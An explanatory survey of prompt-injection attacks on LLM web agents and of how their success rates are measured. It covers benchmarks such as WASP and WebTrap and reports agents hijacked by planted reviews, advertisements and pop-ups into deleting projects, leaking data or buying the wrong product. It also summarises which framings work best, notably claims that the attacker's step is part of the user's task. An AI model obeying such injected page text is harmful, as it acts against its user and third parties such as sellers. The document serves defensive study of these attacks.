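# Prompt-injection attacks on LLM web agents and how often they succeed

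## Web agents and how a page can give them instructions

A web agent is a language model with software that lets it read web pages, click, type and navigate to carry out a user's task. Some are whole browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet, and others are built into an existing browser, such as Google's Gemini in Chrome. Open-source frameworks such as Browser Use let developers connect a language model to a browser. These agents often work in sessions where the user has already logged in, so they can spend the user's money and change their settings.

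A prompt injection is text or an image that steers a web agent towards somebody else's goal. A few sentences of ordinary English in a product review can be enough if the language model acts on them as though the user had written them. The attack does not require a browser flaw or a malicious program.

### The loop of observing, choosing and acting

The user states a task once, in words. The software then captures the current page and passes it to the model along with the task, the model outputs one action, and the software performs that action in the browser. The page changes and the cycle starts again. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAgent*, write the choice of action as

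$$a_t = \Pi(s_t, T, A_t)$$

where $t$ counts the steps, $s_t$ is the state of the page as the agent observes it, $T$ is the task, $A_t$ is the list of actions taken so far, and $\Pi$ is the backbone model, the language model inside the agent. Each action has three parts: an operation, an argument for it and the page element it applies to. For someone who wants a kettle, an early action might be to type (operation) the word "kettle" (argument) into the shop's search box (element).

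Of the three inputs, only $s_t$ comes from the web, so that is where an injection enters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *WAInjectBench* that the attacker's action leads to a new page state, which can trigger further actions of the attacker's choosing. In their example, the attacker takes over a Reddit account by making the agent navigate to the profile page and then submit a new email address.

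How long an injected text stays in the model's input depends on what the agent keeps in its history. In the formula above, the history holds only past actions. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a history that also contains every earlier observation, so a review from step two is still in the input at step ten. Browser Use keeps a history of actions and their results. At every step, its default prompt, reproduced in *AgentTell* (2026), gives the model the user's request, this history, some working notes, the text of the current page with its clickable elements numbered, and sometimes a screenshot.

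### Four forms of a page

Agents receive pages as HTML, an accessibility tree, Markdown or a screenshot, and many combine two of these. The format affects cost and accuracy, and determines which parts of a page can carry an injection.

HTML is the markup from which the browser draws the page. It includes tags, attributes and comments that never appear on the screen. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field for a weight in kilograms that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML. The same field needs only a few lines in the accessibility tree, a structured text version of the page made for screen readers. Each line gives an element's role and label, such as a link named "Home", and usually a number that the model can use to select the element. But many sites label their elements incompletely, which is one reason developers add screenshots.

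Markdown is a light text format that keeps headings and links and drops most other markup. It suits agents that read pages better than agents that click on them. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026), an agent that checks web addresses for phishing, reads pages as Markdown. Its detection performance was very similar with raw HTML and a few points lower with unstructured plain text.

A model that works from a screenshot gives either the coordinates of a click or the number of a box that the software has drawn around a clickable element. A screenshot usually covers only the visible part of the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that a vision-based agent may have to scroll before it can select a button further down, while an agent that reads HTML or the accessibility tree may have that button in its input from the start. The same is true of a review at the bottom of the page.

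The best form for presenting a page to an agent depends on the model. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on web tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, but weaker open-source models often did worse with it. Developers who build agents on strong models therefore have a reason to prefer HTML, the form that contains the most text users never see.

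Attackers can exploit that gap. Xu and colleagues require that their altered page produce exactly the same screenshot as the original, so neither a person nor an agent that works from screenshots alone can see the change. An agent that also reads the HTML receives the injected text. By contrast, *Mind the Web* (2025) lists text inside a picture as a danger for agents that process screenshots, whereas text in an ordinary comment or review can reach agents of every type.

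It is less clear how much the form in which an agent receives the page matters when every form shows the injected text. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) compared the accessibility tree alone with the tree plus a screenshot, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on one calendar site. The attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 cases with the tree alone and 11 of 105 with the screenshot added. The difference is not significant, but a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

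### Why the request and the page end up in one context

A language model takes in the developer's instructions, the user's request, the history and the page as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). Tags mark where each part begins and ends, and developers train models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over anything in a web page. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. Browser Use adds a reminder in its prompt that the user's request "has the highest priority".

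Nothing outside the model enforces the ranking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into the fields of web forms, and the database would run them. The fix was to pass the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database can never execute the entry. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a comparable fix.

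Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned the missing separation into a quantity. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short extra request $x$. Run the model once with $x$ among the data and once with $x$ among the instructions, and measure how far the two outputs differ:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\, D\big(g(s, x+d),\; g(s+x, d)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the model, $D$ measures the difference between two distributions of outputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such triples. A score of zero means the model behaves the same wherever the request appears. For the practical test, they inserted requests with a one-word answer, such as the term for a group of crows, into tasks such as judging the tone of a business report. Among the cases where the model gave the answer when the request was in the instructions, they counted how often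 it did not give the answer when the request was in the data. Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, with GPT-4 at 20.8%. A better prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had also helped to create the test data. These models are now old, but none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data, and later work suggests that role tags are a weak substitute.

The most direct evidence comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for different roles, such as user, tool output and the model's own reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b,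 an open model from OpenAI. The classifier gave the parts written as the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the tags labelled the whole conversation as user text. The style of the text determined the result, and the tags had little effect. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacker's success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least role confusion to 70% where it found the most.

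Training makes models respect the ranking to some degree, and in some models to a great degree. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on conflicting instructions. On average, the models followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones in 84.6% of cases, but followed the user's request over conflicting text from a tool in only 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Several models were better at refusing unauthorised actions than at ignoring text meant to change the language or facts of their answers. Even the top score is an average over prepared tests, whereas an attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works.

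Prompt injection is a harder problem for web agents than for other agents. An agent that calls tools through a programming interface can plan from the interface's description before it reads any outside data. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, observe that a web agent has to look at the page first, and the page mixes the site's own buttons with comments, reviews and advertisements. Browsers track where content comes from and stop code from one site from reading or acting on another site's content. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, argues that this protection disappears once software turns the page into text for a model, because an advertisement and the shop's checkout button are then both just text.

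### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Researchers then mostly had in mind users who typed instructions into a chatbot to override its developer's instructions. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues asked in *Not what you've signed up for* what happens when someone other than the user writes the prompt. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions placed in material that a model is likely to retrieve, and compared processing such material to running a stranger's code.

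An attacker could put the instructions on a public page for a search engine to find, send them by email or hide them in an image. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. When Bing Chat ran in the sidebar of the Edge browser, instructions on the open page affected it even if the user could not see them. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work.

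Wang and colleagues write a direct injection as a change to the user's input from $x$ to $x'$, and an indirect injection as a change to the environment from $\mathcal{E}$ to $\mathcal{E}'$ that leaves $x$ alone. Direct injection requires access to the user's input, which the author of a web page does not normally have, so Wang and colleagues use it only as a reference condition. Greshake and colleagues also describe a case between the two, in which users copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot themselves.

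### What the attacker controls and knows

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker controls and knows. In published work on web agents, the assumed attacker ranges from someone who writes a single comment to someone who owns the entire site.

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | Work that assumes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer or commenter | The text of a post, its rating, an uploaded image | Wang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
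| Seller on a marketplace | A product's description and images | Wang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Advertiser or other third party | An advertisement, an embedded frame, elements that its script adds | Iqbal |
| Site owner, or someone who has taken over the site | Anything on the page | Liu and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |

Researchers disagree about which attackers are worth testing. Wang and colleagues limit their attacker to reviews, ratings and seller-provided information, because real reviewers and sellers can't make arbitrary changes to a page. Xu and colleagues let the attacker edit the page's HTML. They argue that this is realistic because a dishonest developer could slip in a change during routine maintenance, or an honest one could install a contaminated software library. Nikolić and colleagues exclude malicious site owners because visiting such a site is unsafe with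 or without an agent.

Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 on the thousand most popular sites. Browsers treat content that a third party's script writes into a page as the site's own. On the pages Iqbal collected, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. An advertiser may therefore be able to place text that neither the site's owner nor the browser would identify as third-party.

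Besides what they control, attackers differ in what they know about the agent. An attacker with white-box access has the backbone model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Liu and colleagues also include knowledge of the system prompt and of the form in which the agent receives pages. An attacker with black-box access has none of this. Of the six published attacks that Liu and colleagues catalogue, four need only black-box access, one needs the weights, and one has both white-box and black-box versions.

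The term "black-box" covers quite different situations. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who does not know the model, the user's request or how the agent observes the page. Xu and colleagues also call their setting black-box, but they run the target agent many times and train on its successes and failures. Someone who posts a single review on a page has far less information about the agent, so readers cannot judge an attacker's strength from the label alone.

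### A kettle and a review

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a well-reviewed kettle for under $40. The agent searches a shop, compares prices and opens the page for kettle A, which meets the conditions and has thirty reviews. An attacker with an ordinary customer account and no knowledge of the agent wrote one of them. The attacker begins with a normal opinion of the kettle, then adds text addressed to any software that may be reading, meant to make buying kettle B look like part of the user's task.

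The attacker has changed only the page state $s_t$, not the request $T$ or the past actions $A_t$. If the backbone model treats the review as information about kettle A, the agent next clicks A's basket button. If it treats the added sentences as an instruction, the agent goes back and opens the page for B. The visit to B is then added to the past actions, and later steps build on it. The user still ends up with a kettle, possibly a decent one, and may never notice the switch. Wang and colleagues say that checking only the user's task would miss the harm to the seller of kettle A, who has lost a sale.

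The agent has to read the reviews, because the user asked for a well-reviewed product. A review can also manipulate the agent without containing an instruction. For example, someone could falsely write that kettle A leaks and kettle B does not, and the agent might buy B after weighing the evidence as a human shopper would. Of the 991 malicious passages that Liu and colleagues collected from earlier work, 390 contained no explicit instruction.

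## How attack success is measured

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal counts as achieved. Suppose researchers run an agent on $n$ attacked cases, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the attack in case $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

Researchers using this formula still have to decide which outcome scores a 1, which runs to include among the $n$ cases, how many tries the attacker gets at each case, and who judges the outcome. In a hypothetical version of the kettle example, an agent shops 100 times on a site where one review contains an injection. It opens the page with that review in 60 runs, views kettle B in 30 of those, and buys it in 6. The attack success rate is 30% if viewing B counts as success and 6% if only a purchase counts. It is 10% if researchers count only purchases and exclude the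 40 runs in which the agent never opened the page with the review.

### From one matching action to a finished attack

The narrowest test checks a single action, and the attack succeeds if the operation, argument and page element all match what the attacker wanted. Researchers can run this test on a saved copy of a page, without a working website. A click on a different link to the same place counts as a failure, while a matching action counts as a success even if it does no harm by itself. In the Reddit example of the previous section, a matching first click only opens the profile page, and the attacker gains nothing until the agent has also typed a new email address and saved it.

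An end-to-end test measures whether the agent completed the attacker's goal. Many researchers also report intermediate success, meaning the agent started to pursue the goal. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a test of agents that operate a whole computer, reports an attempt rate separately from a success rate based on what the agent executed.

Some definitions of end-to-end success are stricter than others. For an attack that steals a user's session data, *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) reports a strict rate, which counts only runs in which an exact copy of the data reaches the attacker, and an inclusive rate, which also counts runs in which the agent uploaded some other file. *SIR* (2026) counts an attack only if the agent carries out the attacker's command while still pursuing the user's task. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) require the harmful change to be present when the agent stops,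 so an agent that alters a setting and then restores it counts as having recovered. That rule suits altered settings better than leaked secrets, because a leak can't be undone.

### WASP

Much of the later literature builds on *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), an end-to-end test. The researchers set up working copies of Reddit and GitLab (a site for software projects) on their own servers and filled them with real pages. The attacker is an ordinary user who can open an issue or a post and write comments, but cannot change the layout, create pop-ups or edit what other people wrote.

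The attacker has 12 goals on GitLab and 9 on Reddit, all security violations that an agent can actually commit on the copied sites. They include deleting a project, adding the attacker as a project's owner, changing an account's email address and posting an insult. The user's own tasks, which are easier, are to comment on an issue or post or to react to it with a thumbs-up or an upvote. Evtimov and colleagues paired each attacker goal with two user tasks and gave each pair two formats of injection, one in plain text and one that uses a link's address, for a total of 84 cases. They wrote all the injections by hand and did not adapt them to any agent.

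They tested five models in three kinds of agent software and reported diversion and completion separately. A selection of their results shows how far the two can lie apart:

| Agent | Diverted from the user's task | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree, with a warning in its prompt | 16.7% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o, tree and screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
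| GPT-4o-mini, pages delivered as tool output | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1, pages delivered as tool output | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Across all 13 configurations, the injections diverted agents (partial success) in 16.7% to 85.7% of cases, and the agents completed the attacker's goal in 0% to 16.7%. The April 2025 preprint gives these ranges as 16 to 86% and 0 to 17%. The abstract of the final NeurIPS version keeps the upper figure of 86% for partial success but replaces the completion range with the statement that agents "often struggle to fully complete the attacker goals".

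The injected texts behind these figures named the user's task and presented the harmful action as a step towards it. This favours the attacker, because a stranger who posts on a forum rarely knows what an agent's user has asked for. Evtimov and colleagues therefore also tested texts that refer only to "your task", against two agents with a warning in their prompts. Diversion fell from 50.0% to 32.1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 22.6% to 7.1% for GPT-4o. Claude's completion rate fell from 3.6% to zero, and GPT-4o's stayed at 1.2%, or one case in 84.

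### Resistance or lack of skill

Evtimov and colleagues say that attacks divert agents more often than they achieve the attacker's goal because the agents are incompetent. For one user task, they hand-labelled what GPT-4o did after encountering each of the 21 attacker goals. In nearly half the cases, its first action served the attacker. It then sometimes returned to the user's task, but often took irrelevant actions while its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal.

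The same agents also did poorly on ordinary tasks. With no injection present, they completed only 2% to 21% of GitLab and Reddit tasks from an older benchmark, WebArena. The best of them, o1, also completed the most attacker goals, but success on ordinary tasks was only loosely related to success on attacker goals. Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 2% of the ordinary tasks and 6.0% of the attacker goals, while GPT-4o, reading the accessibility tree, completed 19% and 1.2%.

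Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebTrap* that an agent should not count as safe merely because it cannot operate a complicated form. They therefore rebuilt WASP's attacker goals behind a simplified interface, where the agent only has to click but must still choose and confirm each operation in the right order. Their attack spreads three injections along the agent's route and instructs the agent to return to the user's task afterwards. On the longest tasks, this attack led an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus to complete the attacker's goal in 66.7% of the GitLab cases and 77.8% of the Reddit cases. Even WASP's plain-text injection, placed at a single point and given the exact user task, reached 58.3% on GitLab.

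These rates are far higher than any in WASP, but the model, the sites and the user tasks also changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase comes from the interface. Liu, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification can raise absolute rates, but argue that comparisons between attacks remain fair because the interface is the same for every attack. Their figures are best read as estimates of how often an agent will complete an attack when the steps are easier than those on the real GitLab.

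By late 2026, agents had become much better at filling in forms, which allows a more direct check. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, ran WASP's attacks on undefended agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some agents had only a browser, and others could also call the sites' programming interfaces. The injections diverted the agents in 0% to 52.8% of cases, depending on the model, site and tools. The agents completed the attacker's goal in only one of the twelve combinations, where DeepSeek, on the Reddit copy with access to the programming interface, did so in 2 of 36 cases (5.6%).

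Hijacking has not become more effective on WASP as agents have improved, though Evtimov and colleagues had warned that it might. With only a browser, the Claude and Gemini agents in Chow and colleagues' tests completed about half of 581 ordinary WebArena tasks, so they could probably have carried out many of the attacker goals. Lack of skill is a much weaker explanation for the 2026 results than for those of 2025.

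Part of the newer agents' good record may still come from the design of the test. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) point out that WASP's user tasks take one or two steps, while some attacker goals take many steps on other pages. An agent may therefore seem to resist an attack only because the attacker's goal takes too many steps. They adapted 42 of the cases to vary the effort, with goals ranging from ones the agent could reach on the current page to ones several pages away. The attacks still succeeded in only 4.8% of cases with an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B and 7.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

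The same two agents did far worse on another set of 65 cases. In these, the user wanted, for example, to install a program by following advice in a forum thread, a shared file or a colleague's message, and the injection presented a harmful command as a necessary first step. The attacks succeeded in 46.2% and 38.5% of cases, judged by the final state of the machine. Seip and colleagues had also made these injections less conspicuous. They removed an opening in capital letters by which models recognised an injection, and replaced local web addresses from which models had correctly inferred that the site was a mock-up. A model with a single-digit attack success rate on one test can therefore fail about two in five cases on another. The sites, goals and wording all differ from WASP's, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered most.

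A few stronger models did better. Seip and colleagues picked ten cases they considered hard and ran them on Anthropic's computer-use service with its default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two. In both, it sent a sales report to a sender with a lookalike address.

Other researchers suspect that WASP's fixed texts have become less effective. *ceLLMate* (2025) argues that static attacks are no longer much of a challenge for models trained against prompt injection. In *MUZZLE* (2026), WASP's texts achieved 20% end-to-end success, compared with 86.7% for an attack that adapts to the agent. A low attack success rate on WASP in 2026 is therefore good evidence that a model resists WASP's injections, but only weak evidence that it would resist new ones.

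Readers also have to check which of WASP's two rates a paper quotes. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", which are the diversion (intermediate) rates. The abstract of Chow and colleagues gives attack success rates of 25.5% for browser-only agents and 16.2% for agents that can also call the sites' interfaces. These are the means of the six diversion rates in their detailed results. The corresponding means for completed attacks are 0% and 0.9%.

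### Which runs enter the denominator

An injection can only succeed if the agent encounters it, so *From Monoliths to Swarms* recommends reading the success rate alongside the exposure rate, the share of runs in which the agent encountered the attack. A low success rate shows robustness only if exposure was high. Liu, Pan and colleagues placed the first injection on the page that user tasks visit most often, which keeps exposure high and makes the overall success rate higher than it would be for a review on a random page of the site.

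Agents can also be exposed to an injection to different degrees. In WASP, the agent always visits the page with the injection, but in one task it can post a comment saying "we are working on it" without paying attention to the issue's description, which contains the attack. Nikolić and colleagues replaced this task with one in which the right comment depends on whether the description mentions a serious loss of data, so the agent has to read the passage that contains the attack.

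Some average success rates combine attackers with very different powers. Huang and colleagues tested eight models on nine simulated websites and report overall success rates of 15.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 9.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Their attacks include four kinds of page injection, as well as direct injection into the user's request. The two models clicked the injected button or link in only 1.9% and 4.1% of runs with a page injection, respectively, while direct injection succeeded in 32.9% and 32.5% of cases. The page-injection rates are more relevant to an attacker who can only post on a website, because direct injection, which requires the ability to write in the user's name, raises the overall rates considerably.

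A benchmark's average success rate also depends on its mix of sites. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) ran WASP's attacks on a basic agent with several models and found success rates of 36.1% to 61.1% on the Reddit copy and 14.6% to 29.2% on the GitLab copy, so a larger share of Reddit cases would have raised the average for the same agents.

Many of these rates are based on few cases. Each GitLab rate in *WebTrap* comes from 24 cases, so a single case changes it by more than four percentage points. On the longest tasks, the new attack succeeded in 66.7% of cases and WASP's plain text in 58.3%, a difference of two cases. The new attack's 16 successes in 24 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 82%, using the standard Wilson method that *SIR* applies to its own results. The new attack's advantage is clearer on the medium-length GitLab tasks, where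 it succeeded in 58.3% of cases, compared with 25.0% for WASP's plain text.

### Checks of the final state and model judges

Researchers can judge whether an attack succeeded by checking the final state of the environment or by having a language model read the record of the run. WASP uses both methods. Fixed rules check the final state to determine whether the attack was completed, for example whether the stolen data reached the attacker's server. GPT-4o reads the agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether the agent was diverted from the user's task.

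Checking the final state guards against false claims by the agent, which may report sending an email that never reached the outbox. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared coded checks and a model judge with human verdicts on 120 ordinary computer tasks. The coded checks matched the human verdicts on 113 tasks, and the model judge matched them on 95. The judge saw only screenshots and a log, so it had to infer anything they didn't show.

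Coded checks also make mistakes, mostly because their developers did not foresee every valid outcome. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found wrong verdicts in 10 of 57 cases from the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, 5 of 23 from WebArena, and none of 24 from WorkArena. In one WebArena case, the checker rejected a correct list of book recommendations. All three benchmarks' cases were ordinary tasks, but in a security test, the same kind of error would record a completed attack as a failure if the agent reached the attacker's goal by an unexpected route.

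Diversion leaves no reliable trace in the final state, so a model or a person usually has to judge it. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests agents connected to business software, GPT-5.4 rejudged 178 attempts that a Claude Haiku model had already judged. The two gave the same verdict of success, partial success or failure in 89.3% of cases. Haiku found full or partial success in 92 attempts (51.7%) and GPT-5.4 in 100 (56.2%), but Haiku found slightly more full successes, with 65 (36.5%) to GPT-5.4's 62 (34.8%). The judges disagreed mostly about partial success, so a rate that includes it depends more on the judge.

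Liu, Pan and colleagues had two people label 200 individual steps that their model judge had already labelled, and the people and the model agreed on 94% of them. The judge's errors hardly affected the reported rates, even though one compromised step marks the whole run as diverted and small errors could therefore accumulate over a long run. Most of the steps the judge missed were in runs it had already marked because of another step.

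Another option is to define intermediate success narrowly enough for a program to record it. Huang and colleagues log whether the agent clicked on the injected button or link. This removes the need for a judge, but it misses cases where the agent acts on the injection in some other way.

### Utility under attack

An agent can fail to complete an attacker's goals because it stops working, not because it is secure, so Evtimov and colleagues also report utility under attack, the share of the user's own tasks that the agent still completes when an injection is present. The GPT-4o-mini agent in the table above completed none of the attacker's goals, but it also finished only 29.8% of the user's tasks, which were very simple. Chow and colleagues report a similar case from 2026, in which a Gemini 3.5 Flash agent with access to the programming interface on the Reddit copy completed none of the attacker's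 goals and 27.8% of the user's tasks. The injections diverted that agent in more than half of the cases, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt it would have been quite successful.

Utility under attack needs a baseline, because agents also fail tasks when there is no attack. In Huang and colleagues' tests, eight models completed an average of 61.9% of user tasks on clean pages and 44.4% under attack, so the attacks lowered completion by 17.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also measured a baseline, by rerunning a sample of their shopping tasks on unmodified pages.

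Even with a baseline, separate averages for the attacker's goals and the user's tasks cannot show how often both succeeded in the same run. When *WebTrap* tested WASP's plain text on the longest GitLab tasks, the agent completed 58.3% of the attacker's goals and 41.7% of the user's tasks. The share of runs in which both succeeded could therefore be anywhere from zero to 41.7%. This overlap matters because the victim is more likely to notice an attack if the requested work is missing.

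Liu, Pan and colleagues measure "dual-goal success", the share of runs in which the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task. On the long GitLab and Reddit tasks combined, their attack reached 47.6%, and the best of six older attacks reached 17.5%. The older attacks scored lower partly because they were not designed to achieve both goals and included no instruction to return to the user's task.

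Dual-goal success is meaningless when the two goals exclude each other. In the kettle example, the agent buys either A or B, so if it buys B, the user's task has failed. For attacks like this, which replace one value with another, Seip and colleagues add a failure rate, the share of runs that achieved neither goal. This distinguishes an agent that bought the wrong kettle from one that bought neither.

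### Repeated attempts

So far each case has had one attempt. A real attacker can post many reviews, and many agents may read the same one. Success@N is the share of cases in which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds:

$$\mathrm{Success@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le j \le N} y_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if attempt $j$ on case $i$ succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability of success $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the expected value is $1-(1-p)^N$. For a 2% chance and 64 attempts,

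$$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 0.73$$

An attack that fails 49 times out of 50 would thus succeed at least once in about 73% of such series.

Success@N can make a model look far more vulnerable than its plain success rate does. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested agents that call tools rather than browse. Its best attack against GPT-5 had a success rate of about 5% and a Success@4 of 30%. If each of four attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 20%, whether or not the attempts are independent. The two figures therefore cannot be averages over the same attempts, and a reader could not have calculated one from the other.

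Papers also use "attack success rate" for results from repeated runs. *RedTeamCUA* counts an attack as successful in its main results if it works in at least one of three runs, and its appendix gives stricter rates that require success in two or three. In Seip and colleagues' results, the 4.8% for Qwen3.8-27B means success in any of three runs, while the 7.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna comes from a single run. Because attacks on Qwen had three chances to succeed, the gap between the two models is probably wider than the 2.3 points between these rates.

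The 73% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are in practice. Repeated attempts on one case share the model, the page, the user's task and often the injected text. Some cases are consistently easy for the attacker, and others are hopeless. *RedTeamCUA* found tasks on which the attack worked in all three runs. If an injection always works in 2% of cases and never in the rest, the average chance per attempt is still 2%, but at least one of 64 attempts succeeds in only 2% of cases. If it has a 20% chance per attempt in 10% of cases and none elsewhere, the average is again 2%, and at least one of 64 attempts succeeds in about 10% of cases. Differences between cases can only lower the figure from 73%, as long as the average stays at 2% and attempts on the same case are otherwise independent.

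*WebTrap* reports measurements of this effect, with success rates for both one attempt and three. WASP's plain-text attack succeeded in 58.3% of the long GitLab cases with one attempt. Three independent attempts with equal chances would have succeeded in about 93%, but the measured rate for three was 66.7%. In most cases where one attempt failed, the others failed too. In a second environment, where the agent browsed files instead of web pages, *WebTrap*'s own attack rose from 25% with one attempt to 55% with three, close to the 58% expected if attempts were independent. Assuming independence can therefore give a nearly correct estimate or a badly wrong one, and it is impossible to tell which from a single-attempt rate.

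Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure, as AdvAgent does in training, is more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first, so the result may exceed 73%. It may fall below 73% if a moderator deletes the review after the third attempt or the developer updates the model.

For an attacker who posts one review and waits, the number of victims may matter more than the chance of at least one. If 64 agents read the review and each has a 2% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is 64 × 0.02, or about 1.3, whether or not the agents' outcomes are independent. But if the agents all run on the same model and do similar tasks, successes will tend to cluster, with no victims on most sites and many on a few.

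### Questions to ask of a published rate

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Did the agent have to complete the attacker's goal, or only start on it? | For o1 on WASP, the answers are 16.7% and 85.7%. |
| Did the agent meet the injection in every run, and did its task require reading it? | Runs without exposure lower the rate without showing resistance. |
| Could the attacker write only on the page, or also in the user's request? | An average over both describes neither attacker. |
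| Did the attacker know the user's task? | Generic texts diverted agents less often on WASP. |
| How many attempts did each case get, and was one success enough? | A rate over three runs is not comparable with a rate over one. |
| Did researchers check the final state or rely on a model judge? | Model judges differ most over partial success. |
| How many user tasks did the agent finish with and without the injection? | An agent that does nothing has a success rate of zero. |
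| How many cases were there? | With 24 cases, a lead of eight points is two cases. |

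## Injections written by people

The attacks in this section began with a person guessing what might persuade a model, which requires no technical method. Researchers sometimes had a language model vary the wording, but they did not keep revising a text until it worked against a particular agent. The attacks use four approaches: a plain command to drop the current task, a false claim of authority or urgency, a text that presents the attacker's goal as part of the user's task, and a fake page element such as a form field, pop-up or advertisement. Many attacks combine several approaches.

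### Five texts in the same advertisement

In *AdInject*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several of these ideas under the same conditions. They placed an advertisement on the pages of VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, and changed only its text. The agents received the accessibility tree and a screenshot, and the attack succeeded if the agent clicked on the advertisement.

| Text of the advertisement | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
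|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coffee advertisement | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Command to disregard all earlier instructions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Guess at what the user wants | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| False virus alert | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Claim that the click is necessary for the task | 93.5% | 66.7% |

The plain command probably scored zeros because it openly contradicts the user's request and developers train models to refuse this kind of text. Each family has only one text, so a better-written virus alert might have succeeded more often, but the gap between the last row and the others is very large.

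A virus alert works on people by hurrying them, but its effect on agents seems to depend on how they read the page. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) tested a similar alert on a GPT-4-Turbo agent that saw only screenshots. The agent clicked on the alert in 90.0% of steps, compared with 93.3% for pop-ups that mentioned the user's task. When the agent also received the pop-up's text through the accessibility tree, the rate fell to 58.3% for the alert but only to 91.8% for the task-related pop-ups. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text helps models recognise the alert.

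### Authority, urgency and other appeals

*When Bots Take the Bait* tested five appeals familiar from scams against people. Five open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o, worked through 500 tasks on pages built for the study, such as surveys and job applications. An attack counted as successful if the agent's planned actions matched the attacker's goal, such as typing in a card number. The average success rate was 67.5%. The most effective appeals were an extra step inserted into the user's workflow (76.0%) and a message from a falsely trusted sender (75.8%), followed by promised rewards (69.8%), claims that most other people had complied (65.2%) and urgency (62.6%). The order varied between agents. Urgency was the most effective appeal against Browser Use, at 83%, and the least effective against Skyvern, at 43%.

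Persuasion probably explains only part of these rates. In another experiment, the researchers added the attacker's request to the end of a course registration form and varied the text around it. Agents complied in 78.4% of cases when the text presented the request as part of registering for the course the user wanted, and in 48.4% when it named a different course. But agents tend to fill in whatever a form contains, and they complied in 55.0% of cases with no persuasive text. The experiment was small. Every agent's rate is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests 12 runs for each combination of agent and wording.

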